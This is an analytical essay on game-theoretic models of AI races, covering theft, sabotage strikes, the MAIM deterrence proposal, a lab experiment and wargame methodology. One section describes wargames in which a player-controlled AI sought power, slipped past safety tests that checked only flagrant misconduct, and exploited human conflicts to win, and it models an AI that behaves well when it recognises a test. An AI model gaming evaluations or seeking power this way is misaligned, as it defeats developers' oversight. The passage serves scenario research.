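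In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. The attacker can be either the Chinese or the American bloc. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent find out what Alphabet is working on and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the research or prepare to steal it. Military force also appears near the end of games, including nuclear weapons in a few. The facilitators report that military conflict never improves an ending, because it destroys data centres and safety research and gives everyone a reason to rush deployment.

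Being careful about safety does not protect the leader from attack. The facilitators have frequently seen games with very strong safety efforts end badly because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its own values. Carelessness can also provoke an attack, most often by China when two American companies neglect safety while racing each other.

Before the endgame, military force usually involves Taiwan. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards the island, and the Chinese military seized the chipmaker TSMC's factories. The seizures set American and other Western companies back significantly and sometimes helped China, if it could restart production. In other games, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports. These disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the world less stable.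 The facilitators suspect their games understated the damage, because they assumed TSMC's Arizona factories would open earlier than the company later scheduled.

Other writers have made the evidence sound firmer when citing it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, cites the game as one that "regularly observes 'runners-up' engaging in direct military conflict". The facilitators' phrase was "in quite a few games", and their main example was a cyber operation. The rules may also encourage attacks. Hard power and cyber power both count towards victory, and the technology tree includes an autonomous cyber weapon, so players have a reason to acquire the means of attack and may then look for ways to use them.

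### Falling behind in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a different response to falling behind among 338 people. Participants played in pairs, using the Safe-or-Unsafe race that Pham and colleagues later adapted for language models. Choosing Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but increased that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

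The researchers' two main preregistered predictions both failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions made after the first round. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the effect is about 21% and no longer significant. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

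The opponent's last move was a better predictor. For players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

Players in this experiment could choose only Safe or Unsafe, so a player who was behind had no way to attack the leader. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the facilitators' reports, and it can't show whether people who fall behind prefer recklessness to sabotage. Adding a third option, in which a player pays to push the opponent back a step, would test this.

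### Copying progress and cutting supplies

Theft brings the thief closer to the leader's level of progress while the leader keeps its own copy, so the modeller raises the thief's weight. An attack lowers what the target has. No choice of Safe or Fast can do that, so the modeller has to add a new action. If a team spies only to watch a rival, the modeller changes the information structure. One operation can attempt all three, as China and Tencent's did, so a coder should record both what the team tried to do and what it achieved.

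Suppose A has twice B's resources in the baseline model. Both race. A can expect 40 points and B can expect 20. If B steals enough to match A's resources, each can expect 30. The risk of disaster stays at 40%, and the theft only moves 10 points from A to B.

Theft does more harm when the leader is far ahead. If A has ten times B's resources and B steals enough to catch up, A switches from Safe to Fast and the risk doubles, just as if A had published its methods. B gains about 7 points and A loses about 27, so A should be willing to spend far more on security than the theft is worth to B.

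A chip blockade works in the opposite direction, by lowering a rival's weights. If A and B start level and B halves A's weights, B gets 40 and A gets 20. Both still race, so the risk stays at 40%. This resembles the facilitators' finding that blockades slow AI without stopping it. If the blockade also halves B's weights, no payoffs change, because only relative speed matters in the model. If a modeller thinks the delay would let safety research catch up, the model would need to include time.

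### When a strike pays

Suppose now that A and B have agreed to go Safe, which is worth 50 points to each. A breaks the agreement, and B finds out too late to catch up. If B does nothing, A can expect 64 points and B 16. B can instead give up 5 points to strike A's project, and the strike succeeds with probability p. A successful strike leaves A with 20 points and B with 50, before subtracting the 5. A failed strike leaves the race as it was.

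B gains from striking if

50p + 16(1 − p) − 5 > 16, or p > 5/34, about 0.15.

If A expects the strike, it keeps the agreement when

64(1 − p) + 20p < 50, or p > 14/44, about 0.32.

| Chance of success | B's response to a breach | A's payoff from a breach | What the game record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Does nothing | 64 | A breach and no attack |
| 0.25 | Strikes | 53 | A breach and an attack |
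| 0.40 | Would strike | 46.4 | No breach and no attack |

Between 0.15 and 0.32, B's strike is good enough to be worth trying but not to deter A. Above 0.32, the threat deters A, so B doesn't have to carry it out. Counting attacks therefore misses the threats that worked, as does counting nationalizations.

B could try to steal A's work instead. Suppose a theft also costs 5 points and success would put both developers in a level race worth 30 points to each. Theft is then worthwhile for B when its chance of success is above 0.36, and the prospect of theft deters A when that chance is above 0.41. If theft and a strike cost the same, B should prefer theft only if it is at least 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

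The range in which attacks happen depends on how bad it is to lose. If B expects 0 from losing instead of 16, B does better by striking when p is above 0.10. A's calculation does not change, so the range in which B attacks without deterring A widens. A state that sees defeat as the end of its independence would attack on even worse odds.

The number of points a side sacrifices to strike has the opposite effect. If it is more than about 11, any strike worth carrying out is also likely enough to succeed that it deters the breach, and the range disappears. Game records should therefore contain more attacks that require a small sacrifice than attacks that require a large one. Intelligence Rising fits this, since teams use cyber power throughout the game and seldom use military force before the end. But players also seem to feel that cyberattacks break fewer norms, which would produce the same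 pattern.

These thresholds assume an agreement worth 50 to A, but few games of Intelligence Rising produce any agreement. If A could only exchange its lead for a level race worth 30, a strike would have to succeed more than 77% of the time to deter A. Over a wide range of success rates, a strike would be worth attempting but would not deter A. This may be why the facilitators see so many attacks by the runner-up.

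Players may also overestimate what they gain by winning a fight. If a successful strike started a war that left B with 30 instead of 50, B should strike only when p is above 0.36. The facilitators remarked that war never improves an ending, so 30 may be the more realistic figure, or some attackers may fear losing so much that they accept a bad outcome to avoid it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

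In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

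*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and suggests the world may end up there by default. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and the poisoning of AI models, and in extreme cases extend to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and had the means to stop it.

The strike calculation multiplies the probabilities of these two conditions. If B notices a breach in time with probability v and its strike works with probability p, A keeps the agreement only when v × p is above 0.32. If the strike works half the time, B must notice more than 64% of breaches to deter A. A state with excellent weapons may therefore fail to deter anyone if its intelligence is poor.

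In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal and argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a racing developer would rather spend on research.

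### Visibility and false alarms

Several critics doubt that states could tell when to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that the difficulty of recognising the critical moment could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary of the criticism, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear that states will attack too early because of poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that a sudden jump in capabilities could catch a state off guard.

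The strike calculation can include false alarms. Suppose B isn't sure whether A has broken the agreement, a strike would succeed half the time, and a mistaken strike would start a full race worth 30 points to B, before the deduction of 5. B should then strike only if it is at least 68% sure of a breach. If B expected to lose 100 points by being left behind, instead of getting 16, it should strike when it is only 26% sure. At that threshold, nearly three in four strikes would hit a state that had kept the agreement.

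Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to strike with or without a doctrine for it. They argue that MAIM would make this temptation less dangerous because states would agree on a ladder of responses, so that mild sabotage could serve as a warning, and would open their projects to inspection. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but the improvement comes mostly from inspections, whose detection rates nobody knows. A state that announced it was ready to strike before the inspections existed might also make its rival more nervous.

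Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that two states could go to war with each expecting to win, because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles and a secret cyberattack may already have compromised one side without its knowledge. In the model, A and B would then have different estimates of p. If A thinks a strike by B would succeed 20% of the time, it breaks the agreement and expects about 55 points. If the true figure is 40%, A averages 46.4 and would have done better to keep the agreement. B can't easily correct A's estimate, because revealing how it would get into A's systems would let A fix the vulnerability. Cyberweapons are therefore poor deterrents, because the secrecy that keeps them useful for attack also stops B from showing A what they can do.

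Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the warning line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis that it might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if inspections made them enforceable. They also think some ambiguity about the line is useful. American generals, for example, have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

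### Hardened targets and weak punishments

A developer can also defend itself. If B's strike would succeed 40% of the time, A keeps the agreement and gets 50 points. If A could protect its data centres well enough to push that chance below 15%, B would not strike, and A could break the agreement and get 64. This protection is therefore worth up to 14 points to a developer that plans to cheat. Lowering the chance only to 25% gains A just 3 points, and it leads to an actual attack, because the threat no longer deters A from breaking the agreement and B still strikes when it does.

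Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening that their rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardens its projects anyway and refuses to negotiate, they think its rivals will at least know its intentions and will have slowed it down by making it pay for defences. Yet a state may protect its data centres for innocent reasons, such as keeping out the thieves who are so active in Intelligence Rising. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that speed is also a defence, because a state that reaches superintelligence before the strike can prevent it. MAIM would then give a state that fears an attack a reason to go faster.

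Rehman and colleagues raise what may be the most serious problem. A state loses about as much by stopping its project voluntarily as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. In the model, whether the threat deters A depends on what restraint is worth. If restraint is worth 50 points, A has a good deal to lose by provoking a strike. If it were worth only 20, which is what A gets after a successful strike, no strike could deter A unless success was certain, because without restraint A would get 20 at worst and 64 at best.

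Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a state that insists on racing, since it raises the cost of the riskiest methods. They also expect deterrence to lead to agreements that benefit both sides. The second reply matters more, because restraint is worth 50 only under a mutual agreement. MAIM may be able to support a good agreement, but it is a poor substitute for one.

Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. The strike calculation supports them on this point, because A's payoff doesn't depend on knowing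 who struck. But a mild attack meant as a warning works only if the target can guess who attacked and why.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with the conditions for deterrence and discusses an earlier idea, an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That idea assumes that outsiders can detect and interrupt dangerous progress, and that interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human AI. If a developer could rebuild quickly from backups, p would have to mean the chance of stopping the project for good, which is lower than the chance of hitting the data centre.

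### Formal models of sabotage and preventive war

Formal models from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the proposal. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation. In Root's first model, sabotage replaces racing as the harmful choice both sides make, whereas under MAIM it is a threat that both hope never to carry out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* cites proposals to sustain cooperation with such threats, but the firms in its model choose only their speed.

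*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) explains why fear of a disaster may restrain nuclear powers but not AI developers. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. A developer that refrains from deploying AI still suffers if its rival's system causes a disaster. With the numbers used earlier for Tan's model, a developer prefers to go first once the prize exceeds about 21, however bad a disaster would be. In contrast, a nuclear first strike with a cost of 10 and an 80% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 37.5 when failure brings a loss of 100, or 62.5 when the loss is 200.

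"Preemption" in Tan's title means deploying first, and neither developer in the model can attack the other. The result therefore doesn't refute MAIM, which is supposed to stop a project before anyone deploys it. But it shows that a modeller can't rely on the size of the catastrophe to deter developers.

The leader could also try to remove the motive for an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible when the likely winner can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model such a promise. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It first commits to a penalty, m, that it will incur if it uses the advantage to threaten State B's survival. B then either starts a preventive war, in which each side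 loses c, or lets A continue. If B lets A continue and A then threatens its survival, B loses V_B, which is more than c.

The promise works only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as what an aggressive A would gain by domination. With a smaller penalty, the promise is no evidence of A's intentions, because an aggressive state would make it too, wait until it was powerful, and break it. The penalty also has to matter after the balance of power has changed. By then, sums that look enormous today may seem trivial, and the government that made the promise may have left office.

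Patell and Guest are more hopeful when B has doubts about the threat. With their payoffs, B should tolerate any chance of being attacked below c/V_B. If B would lose 20 points in a war and 100 if dominated, that limit is 20%. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that AI can provide such an advantage, a 50% chance that A will be the one to get it if it can, and a 50% chance that A would abuse it once A had it. The combined chance is 12.5%, so B has no reason to go to war. A modest amount of reassurance could therefore be enough. The options range from public commitments to more speculative devices, such as weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

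However, reassurance and deterrence can conflict. In the strike calculation, suppose A convinces B that losing the race would leave B with 40 points instead of 16. B should then strike only if its chance of success is above 50%. At a 40% chance, the threat of a strike previously protected the agreement, but now B would accept the breach and A would be free to race.

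## When a recurring move belongs in the model

The conflict between reassurance and deterrence appears only in a model that contains both. Any part a modeller adds can interact with the others in this way, and most additions also need numbers that nobody has measured. So seeing a move in several games is not enough reason to include it.

### Six moves compared

The risks in this table are risks of disaster in the baseline model and its extensions.

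| Move | What the record must show | What changes in the model | What changes in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Whether each member can still choose its own speed | A merger removes a player. A restraint pact keeps every player and adds a promise | With three developers, a merger of two cuts the risk from 60% to 40%. A pact between two cuts it to 20%, but each member gains by cheating |
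| Side payment | Who pays whom, for what, and whether the promise is binding | A payoff term, plus an earlier stage if players choose their offers | Mutual promises of more than 14 points cut the risk from 40% to zero |
| Nationalization | Who has the final say over speed and deployment afterwards | The state becomes a player and the companies it seizes stop being players | Taking over both domestic companies cuts the risk from 40% to zero, or from 60% to 40% with a foreign rival |
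| Defection | When the parties made the promise, when one broke it, and when the others found out | Timing and information | Restraint lasts only if punishment is likely to come in time |
| Public disclosure | What others can do afterwards that they couldn't do before | Published methods change weights or risks. News of progress changes information | If a leader with ten times its rival's resources publishes its methods, the risk rises from 20% to 40%. Faster news of a breach helps agreements last |
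| Theft and attack | What the team tried to do and what it achieved | Theft raises the thief's weight. An attack is a new action | Theft from a leader that far ahead also doubles the risk. A strike deters a breach if its chance of success is above 32% |

Several of these moves need no new part. Theft and state backing change the weights, which the baseline model already contains, and a safety publication changes the risk from each Fast project. A modeller should try changing an existing number before adding a part.

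If that isn't enough, the move may need a new player, with its own aims and choices that affect someone else. The government in the nationalization model has both. A US election in Intelligence Rising has neither, because the rules schedule it, so a modeller should treat it as a chance event. An inspector with a fixed routine can be modelled as a probability of detection, but one who decides when to visit and wants to avoid false accusations is a player.

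A move needs a new action only if the existing actions can't express it. A strike needs a new action, but a player can break a restraint pact by choosing the existing action Fast.

If the choices stay the same but their value changes, the modeller adds a payoff term, such as one for the embarrassment of ministers who have to restrain a company they funded. Otherwise, the modeller changes who knows what or who moves when.

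Some moves fit more than one rule. A payment, for example, is a payoff term if its amount is fixed. If the players choose the amount, the offer is an action in an earlier stage, and only this version can represent a player who uses an offer to gain an advantage.

The modeller should then solve the model with and without the new part, and keep the part only if it changes the answer to the question under study. For example, if both governments double their developers' weights, the risk and the payoffs stay the same, so someone who wants to know only the risk can leave the doubling out. They can also leave out theft between developers that are close together, but not when the leader has ten times its rival's resources.

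### The AI system as a player

The baseline model and Intelligence Rising both leave the AI's behaviour to chance. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, a participant plays the AI, so the AI can wait, bargain and deceive.

A participant in two of these exercises described a game that the AIs won. In that game, the AI sought power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Everyone of strategic importance came to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. Choices like these depend on what the other players do, so a die roll can't represent them.

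Suppose the risk in the baseline model comes from AI systems whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions, and a new test finds half of these systems in time to repair them. If the AI is modeled as a chance event, the test cuts the risk that each Fast project adds from 20 percentage points to 10. Both developers still race, but the total risk falls from 40% to 20%, and each developer's expected payoff rises from 30 points to 40.

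Suppose a dangerous AI behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, testing leaves the total risk at 40%. If it recognises half of them, each Fast project adds 15 points, the total risk is 30%, and each developer can expect 35.

The modeller can then remove the AI from the list of players and set the risk from each Fast project at 10 + 10t points, where t is the AI's chance of recognising a test. This shortcut works because the AI moves last and its response is easy to predict. It would not work if the AI could act before the developers chose their speeds, perhaps by persuading one of them to break an agreement.

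The modeller also has to decide how many AI players to include. In the exercise, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. But the copies in one company's data centres had nearly the same instructions and worked together, and at one point they made up more than half of all AIs. The five largest groups controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Someone else involved in the game therefore thought that one to four major AI players, plus some minor ones, would be a reasonable approximation. Under the rule for players, copies that share goals and act together count as one player, however many there are, and copies with opposed instructions count separately.

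These exercises are better evidence that an AI player can change the result than evidence of how a real AI would behave. A person plays the AI, and the organisers choose the list of goals it might draw from, so the share of games with a hostile AI mostly reflects that list. The participant was also unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

### Teams that seldom affected the outcome

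The designers of Intelligence Rising dropped the teams that had neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that such parties might make only a marginal difference in reality too, but they would like to see a larger wargame with many more of them.

These teams had aims but few choices that affected anyone else, so they don't meet the rule for players. A small country that would suffer in a disaster should be counted in the harm, but it needs to be a player only if it can affect the race.

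However, a party can have influence without much research capacity. A latecomer with a quarter of the leaders' speed has little chance of winning, but by racing it raises the risk in the baseline model from 40% to 60%. A chip supplier can have influence without a laboratory. If it rationed chips so that a Fast project's weight fell from 4 to 1.6, both developers would do better by going Safe, and the race would stop.

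The designers tried the extra teams in free-form games, which they stopped running in 2019. At the time, they thought the leading laboratory's main advantage was its concentration of research talent. They now see computing power as a dominant factor, so a team that controlled chips might matter more.

A chip supplier should be a player only if it decides for itself whom to supply. If its government decides who may buy the chips, rationing is the government's action. If the supplier sells to anyone who can pay, the supply of chips is just a number in the model.

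### Why counting moves can mislead

Including only the moves that players make most often would remove the threats that work. When the threat of a strike deters A from breaking its agreement with B, the strike never appears in the record of the game. If the modeller then deletes the strike because nobody used it, A breaks the agreement in the revised model.

One remedy is to ask each team after the game which moves it considered and rejected, and why. *Planning for the Kamikazes* (Hanley, 2017) describes a more thorough method used at the US Naval War College. In some of the college's Halsey games, one side learns the other's plan and adjusts its own, and then the sides swap, repeating this until they reach a Nash equilibrium. If a team drops an attack after seeing the planned response, the record shows that the threat worked. The method is slow, though, and the Halsey team went from one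 game per trimester to one a year as it studied the details more closely.

Rare moves are also easy to miss. If a move occurs in a fraction f of games and the games are independent, the chance of not seeing it in 17 games is (1 − f)^17, which is 5% when f is about 0.16. So a move absent from the 17 documented games of Intelligence Rising could still occur in up to about 16% of such games, using the usual 95% upper bound. If it were absent from all 43 games, the bound would be about 7%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 games, or roughly 1,400 hours of play.

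Even the 16% bound is too low, because the games are not independent. The same three facilitators ran them and exchanged lessons. If games with the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.2, and each facilitator had filled in about a third of the forms, the 17 games would provide only as much evidence as about nine independent ones, and the bound would rise to nearly 30%. Nobody has measured this correlation, so the 30% only illustrates how much it could weaken the evidence.

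Seeing a move once isn't much more informative. If a move appears in one of 17 independent games, the 95% interval for its frequency runs from about 0.1% to 29%. In RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), Yuna Huh Wong writes that when the same people replay the same game, the result may differ in ways that are hard to understand.

The title of Hanley's article comes from an example of a missing move. Admiral Chester Nimitz recalled in 1960 that so many officers at the Naval War College had played out a war with Japan that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks. Hanley considers this an overstatement but thinks the games did help Nimitz understand events and adjust his strategy. To find more missing moves, Hanley proposes pooling the records of games about the same conflict, wherever people play them, and writing them out as game trees.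 Organisers of AI strategy games could do the same if they agreed on a codebook.

### Moves that the game creates

A move can also be common because the rules, the facilitator or the choice of participants encourage it. Researchers can check for such a game artefact by changing one of these and seeing whether the move returns.

Some rules are easy to change. Hard power and cyber power count towards victory in Intelligence Rising, so designers could remove them from the victory conditions in half of the games and see whether the side that is behind still attacks. They already made one major change in 2023, when they added a "policy tree" that reflects research on how to govern advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues exclude games with the tree from their analysis, but comparing them with games without it would show whether government teams still struggle to come up with effective regulation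 when the game offers them policies.

Designers could check the facilitator's influence by giving several facilitators the same written orders and having each decide the results separately. If one lets a US nationalization succeed and another blocks it, the outcome is weak evidence about American politics. This check takes little work because nobody has to replay the game. When players might doubt a single facilitator's objectivity, some wargames also use a white cell, one or more people whose only role is to decide what happens.

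Participants are harder to vary. The groups that played Intelligence Rising included seven from think tanks or charities, seven university courses, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurance companies. A coder could compare them, but any difference based on four games would be very uncertain. Some games were online and others in person. The facilitators thought people were more creative in person but saw no direct effect on the storylines.

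With language models as players, researchers could run many more games. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studied language models playing through nuclear crises between fictional states and found systematic differences in their behaviour. A move that only one language model makes could therefore be a peculiarity of that model. Even a move that several make should also appear in games with human players before a modeller relies on it.

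These tests need many games. Suppose players defect from 80% of agreements when the facilitator privately asks whether they will comply, and from 40% when the facilitator doesn't ask. Designers would need about 23 agreements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the 5% significance level. That is more agreements than there were games in the whole study, and few of those games produced an agreement. Starting each session with a treaty already in force would be quicker.

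A move that disappears when a rule changes may not be a game artefact, because the rule may represent something real. Removing secret actions would prevent secret defections, for example, but real governments can act in secret. A move that survives every rule change could still reflect a belief that all the participants share. Wong suggests asking players afterwards what would have to be true for their conclusions about the game to be wrong. This could reveal such beliefs with almost no extra effort.

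### Davis's model-game-model cycle

An analyst can also start with a model and use a game to find out what it lacks. RAND researcher Paul Davis tried this with planning for a crisis on the Korean peninsula in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (2017). He began with a model based on existing theory, then used a game played in Seoul to explore what options decision-makers might consider, how they would judge those options, and what they were uncertain about. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but exposed some shortcomings, which led to a new version with additional options and considerations. Davis counted this as one cycle and planned more.

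*Deterrence and Stability for the Korean Peninsula*, from a joint project by RAND and the South Korean institute KIDA, suggests what a simple model of such a crisis can leave out. It says deterrence may fail because of an accident, or because leaders misperceive events, misunderstand their adversary or reason badly. It also notes that American planners in the 1970s didn't know whether future Soviet leaders would think as the planners did or would believe in winning a nuclear war, so they concluded that US forces had to deter even the most warlike leaders they could imagine.

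A race modeller can represent this kind of doubt by varying an existing player's payoffs. For instance, a government might see a lost race as a setback or as the end of its independence. Davis (2022), in *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, uses the term "multiscenario analysis" for work that varies assumptions about the adversary's thinking along with other uncertainties. The chapter links wargames to a highly simplified computational model, which makes it practical to try many combinations.

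Davis recommends the cycle when a model already contains a lot of knowledge but may not cover all the issues and options that decision-makers face. Other methods work better when no good model exists, when the aim is to find fresh ideas, or when the people concerned need to help build the model from the start. AI race models seem to fit the first description fairly well, since they cover the choice between speed and safety in detail but give players few other options.

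The type of game also matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Elizabeth Bartels's classification, which separates games for finding new options from games that compare decisions under different conditions. A modeller could use the first type to collect moves and the second to test for game artefacts. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, but its open-ended actions also make it useful for exploring possible futures.

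Models can also inform games. *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (2018) compared a model of cyberattack and defence with a tabletop wargame, then recommended ways to use game theory to make such exercises more accurate. A model of an AI race could identify the numbers that matter most, so that designers can focus on them. For example, if a strike deters a breach only when its chance of success is above 32%, a game in which every strike has a 10% chance can't provide much evidence about deterrence.

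### When players discover a move

A move that a game reveals to the modeller may also be new to the players. Ordinary game theory assumes that all players know the full list of actions, even if they can't see which ones the others choose. Games with unawareness drop this assumption. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) explains that players in these games can take only the actions they are aware of. They may also not realise that anything is missing. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) gives an example in which one player knows the other can move up or down, but is unaware of a third move and unaware of being unaware.

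*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) illustrates how play can reveal such a move. A manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do, and delegating is better for her in both cases. But the agent has a third option, which gives the agent a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, and the agent takes it. The next time, they play what Schipper calls a "discovered version" of the game, in which she knows about the third option and does the job herself.

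Schipper distinguishes discovery, which adds possibilities to a player's view of the game, from learning, which rules them out. The manager's first choice was rational given what she knew, but the result can't be a stable equilibrium, because playing the game once changes her view of it.

The same two steps can occur in the race model. Suppose A and B have agreed to go Safe, and A has never thought of sabotage. A expects 64 points from breaking the agreement and 50 from keeping it, so A breaks it. B finds out too late to catch up. B would get 16 points by doing nothing. Striking lowers its payoff by 5 points but has a 40% chance of success, so B would get 24.6 on average. B therefore strikes, which reduces A's average payoff to 46.4.

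In the discovered version, A knows about strikes, so it compares 46.4 with 50 and keeps the agreement. The attack disappears from the game record, although B is as able and willing to strike as before. A coder who combined games by new and experienced players might conclude that attacks are fairly uncommon and miss that new players provoke them while experienced players avoid them.

If a modeller gives B the strike and A knows about it from the start, the model contains only the second step. This may be right for governments today, since Hendrycks and others have publicly proposed using sabotage as a deterrent. For a move newly invented in a game, the modeller should solve the model both with and without the other side knowing about the move in advance, because its first use may catch them unprepared.

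Schipper's process keeps the same players from one round to the next, whereas in Intelligence Rising it is the facilitators who return. If they mention a move from an earlier session or make it easy to carry out, they can pass it on to a new group, and the record will look as if each group thought of it separately. Coders should therefore note who first mentioned each move.

Schipper proves that every finite game of this kind has a process of rational play and discovery that ends in a version of the game where the players discover nothing more. They may still have different views of the game at that point, because an action that nobody has a reason to use can stay hidden. So the modeller's list of moves may be incomplete even when a series of strategy games stops producing new ones. Changing the starting position or the players' aims might make a hidden move worthwhile.

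### The case for small models

The baseline model has two numbers that a modeller can vary: the advantage of speed and the risk from each Fast project. Adding all six kinds of move would require at least ten more. These would include the value of independence, the size of a payment, the cost of a takeover, the state's extra loss from a disaster, and the embarrassment of restraining a national champion. The modeller would also need the discount factor, the chance that a breach is decisive, the delay before anyone discovers it, and the cost and success rate of a strike.

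Testing every combination of low, middle and high values would take nine runs of the baseline model and 531,441 of the full one. A computer could handle this easily, but people would struggle to understand the results, and a modeller could probably find a combination that supported almost any policy. Game records would not narrow the range of values much, because players rarely put a number on how bad a disaster or a broken promise would be for them.

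The numbers for impatience, decisive breaches, late discovery and missed inspections all led to the same threshold of about 0.41, because in each case the developer weighs a gain of 14 points against a punishment that may come late or not at all. A single number for how likely and how prompt punishment is can replace these four, unless the modeller wants to study why punishment fails.

Adding parts can also produce so many equilibria that the model can explain almost any game record after the fact. The one-shot baseline model has only one equilibrium, in which both developers race. If the race repeats and the developers are patient enough, a standard result called the folk theorem shows that they can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs above 30 each. For example, they could both hold back and average 50 each, or take turns racing and average 40 each. Both racing forever, for 30 each,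 is also an equilibrium.

Such a model can still rule out some outcomes. For example, restraint is not an equilibrium if punishment is too unlikely or too slow. Hanley quotes a similar view, that for most real problems game theory can only rule out some decisions and perhaps suggest which players have a reason to work together. Repeated strategy games could help show which of the remaining equilibria people actually reach, provided the pattern passes the checks for game artefacts.

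Another objection is that games are too weak as evidence to justify changing a model. Wong argues that a wargame can't prove a theory, because too many factors affect the result and nobody knows how far it applies to reality. Sponsors may also want a certain outcome, and they seldom invite people who are hostile to their ideas. These are good reasons not to take probabilities or payoffs from a handful of games.

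This objection is weaker when applied to taking moves from games. Wong also notes that a game can count against a theory if plausible play leads to a result that the theory excludes. Similarly, one plausible move outside the modeller's list shows that the list is incomplete. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* points out that simulations can model escalation only with the responses that someone has loaded into them, so running a simulation more times won't add the missing move.

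*Wargames as Data* (2023) defends wargames more broadly, as a compromise between surveys, whose respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, and simulations, which leave out human decisions. Each game strikes this balance differently, so researchers can choose other methods to make up for its particular weaknesses. For example, a game about an AI race might suggest that companies would accept payment to slow down, and a survey or experiment could then estimate how much they would want.

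Analysts still disagree about how much detail a useful model needs. Wong has come to think that simple theories often don't help with real decisions because so much depends on context, and Hanley complains that most results in game theory come from toy models that lack the context decision-makers care about. Davis has had better experiences with small models. *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (Davis, 2016) reviews three decades of modelling how leaders such as Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il might reason. Some models were complex computer programs and others were exceptionally simple, and Davis reports that the work yielded useful insights.

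For AI races, several small models are probably more useful than one large one. A modeller can add one move at a time to the baseline and check what each addition changes. Six kinds of move make fifteen possible pairs, but the modeller needs to combine only those that affect each other in the games or the calculations. Nationalization and foreign competition clearly belong in the same model, because a foreign rival cuts the state's gain from a takeover, before costs, from 40 points to 13.3. Theft and the embarrassment of restraining a national champion can stay in separate models until someone finds a reason in a game to combine them.
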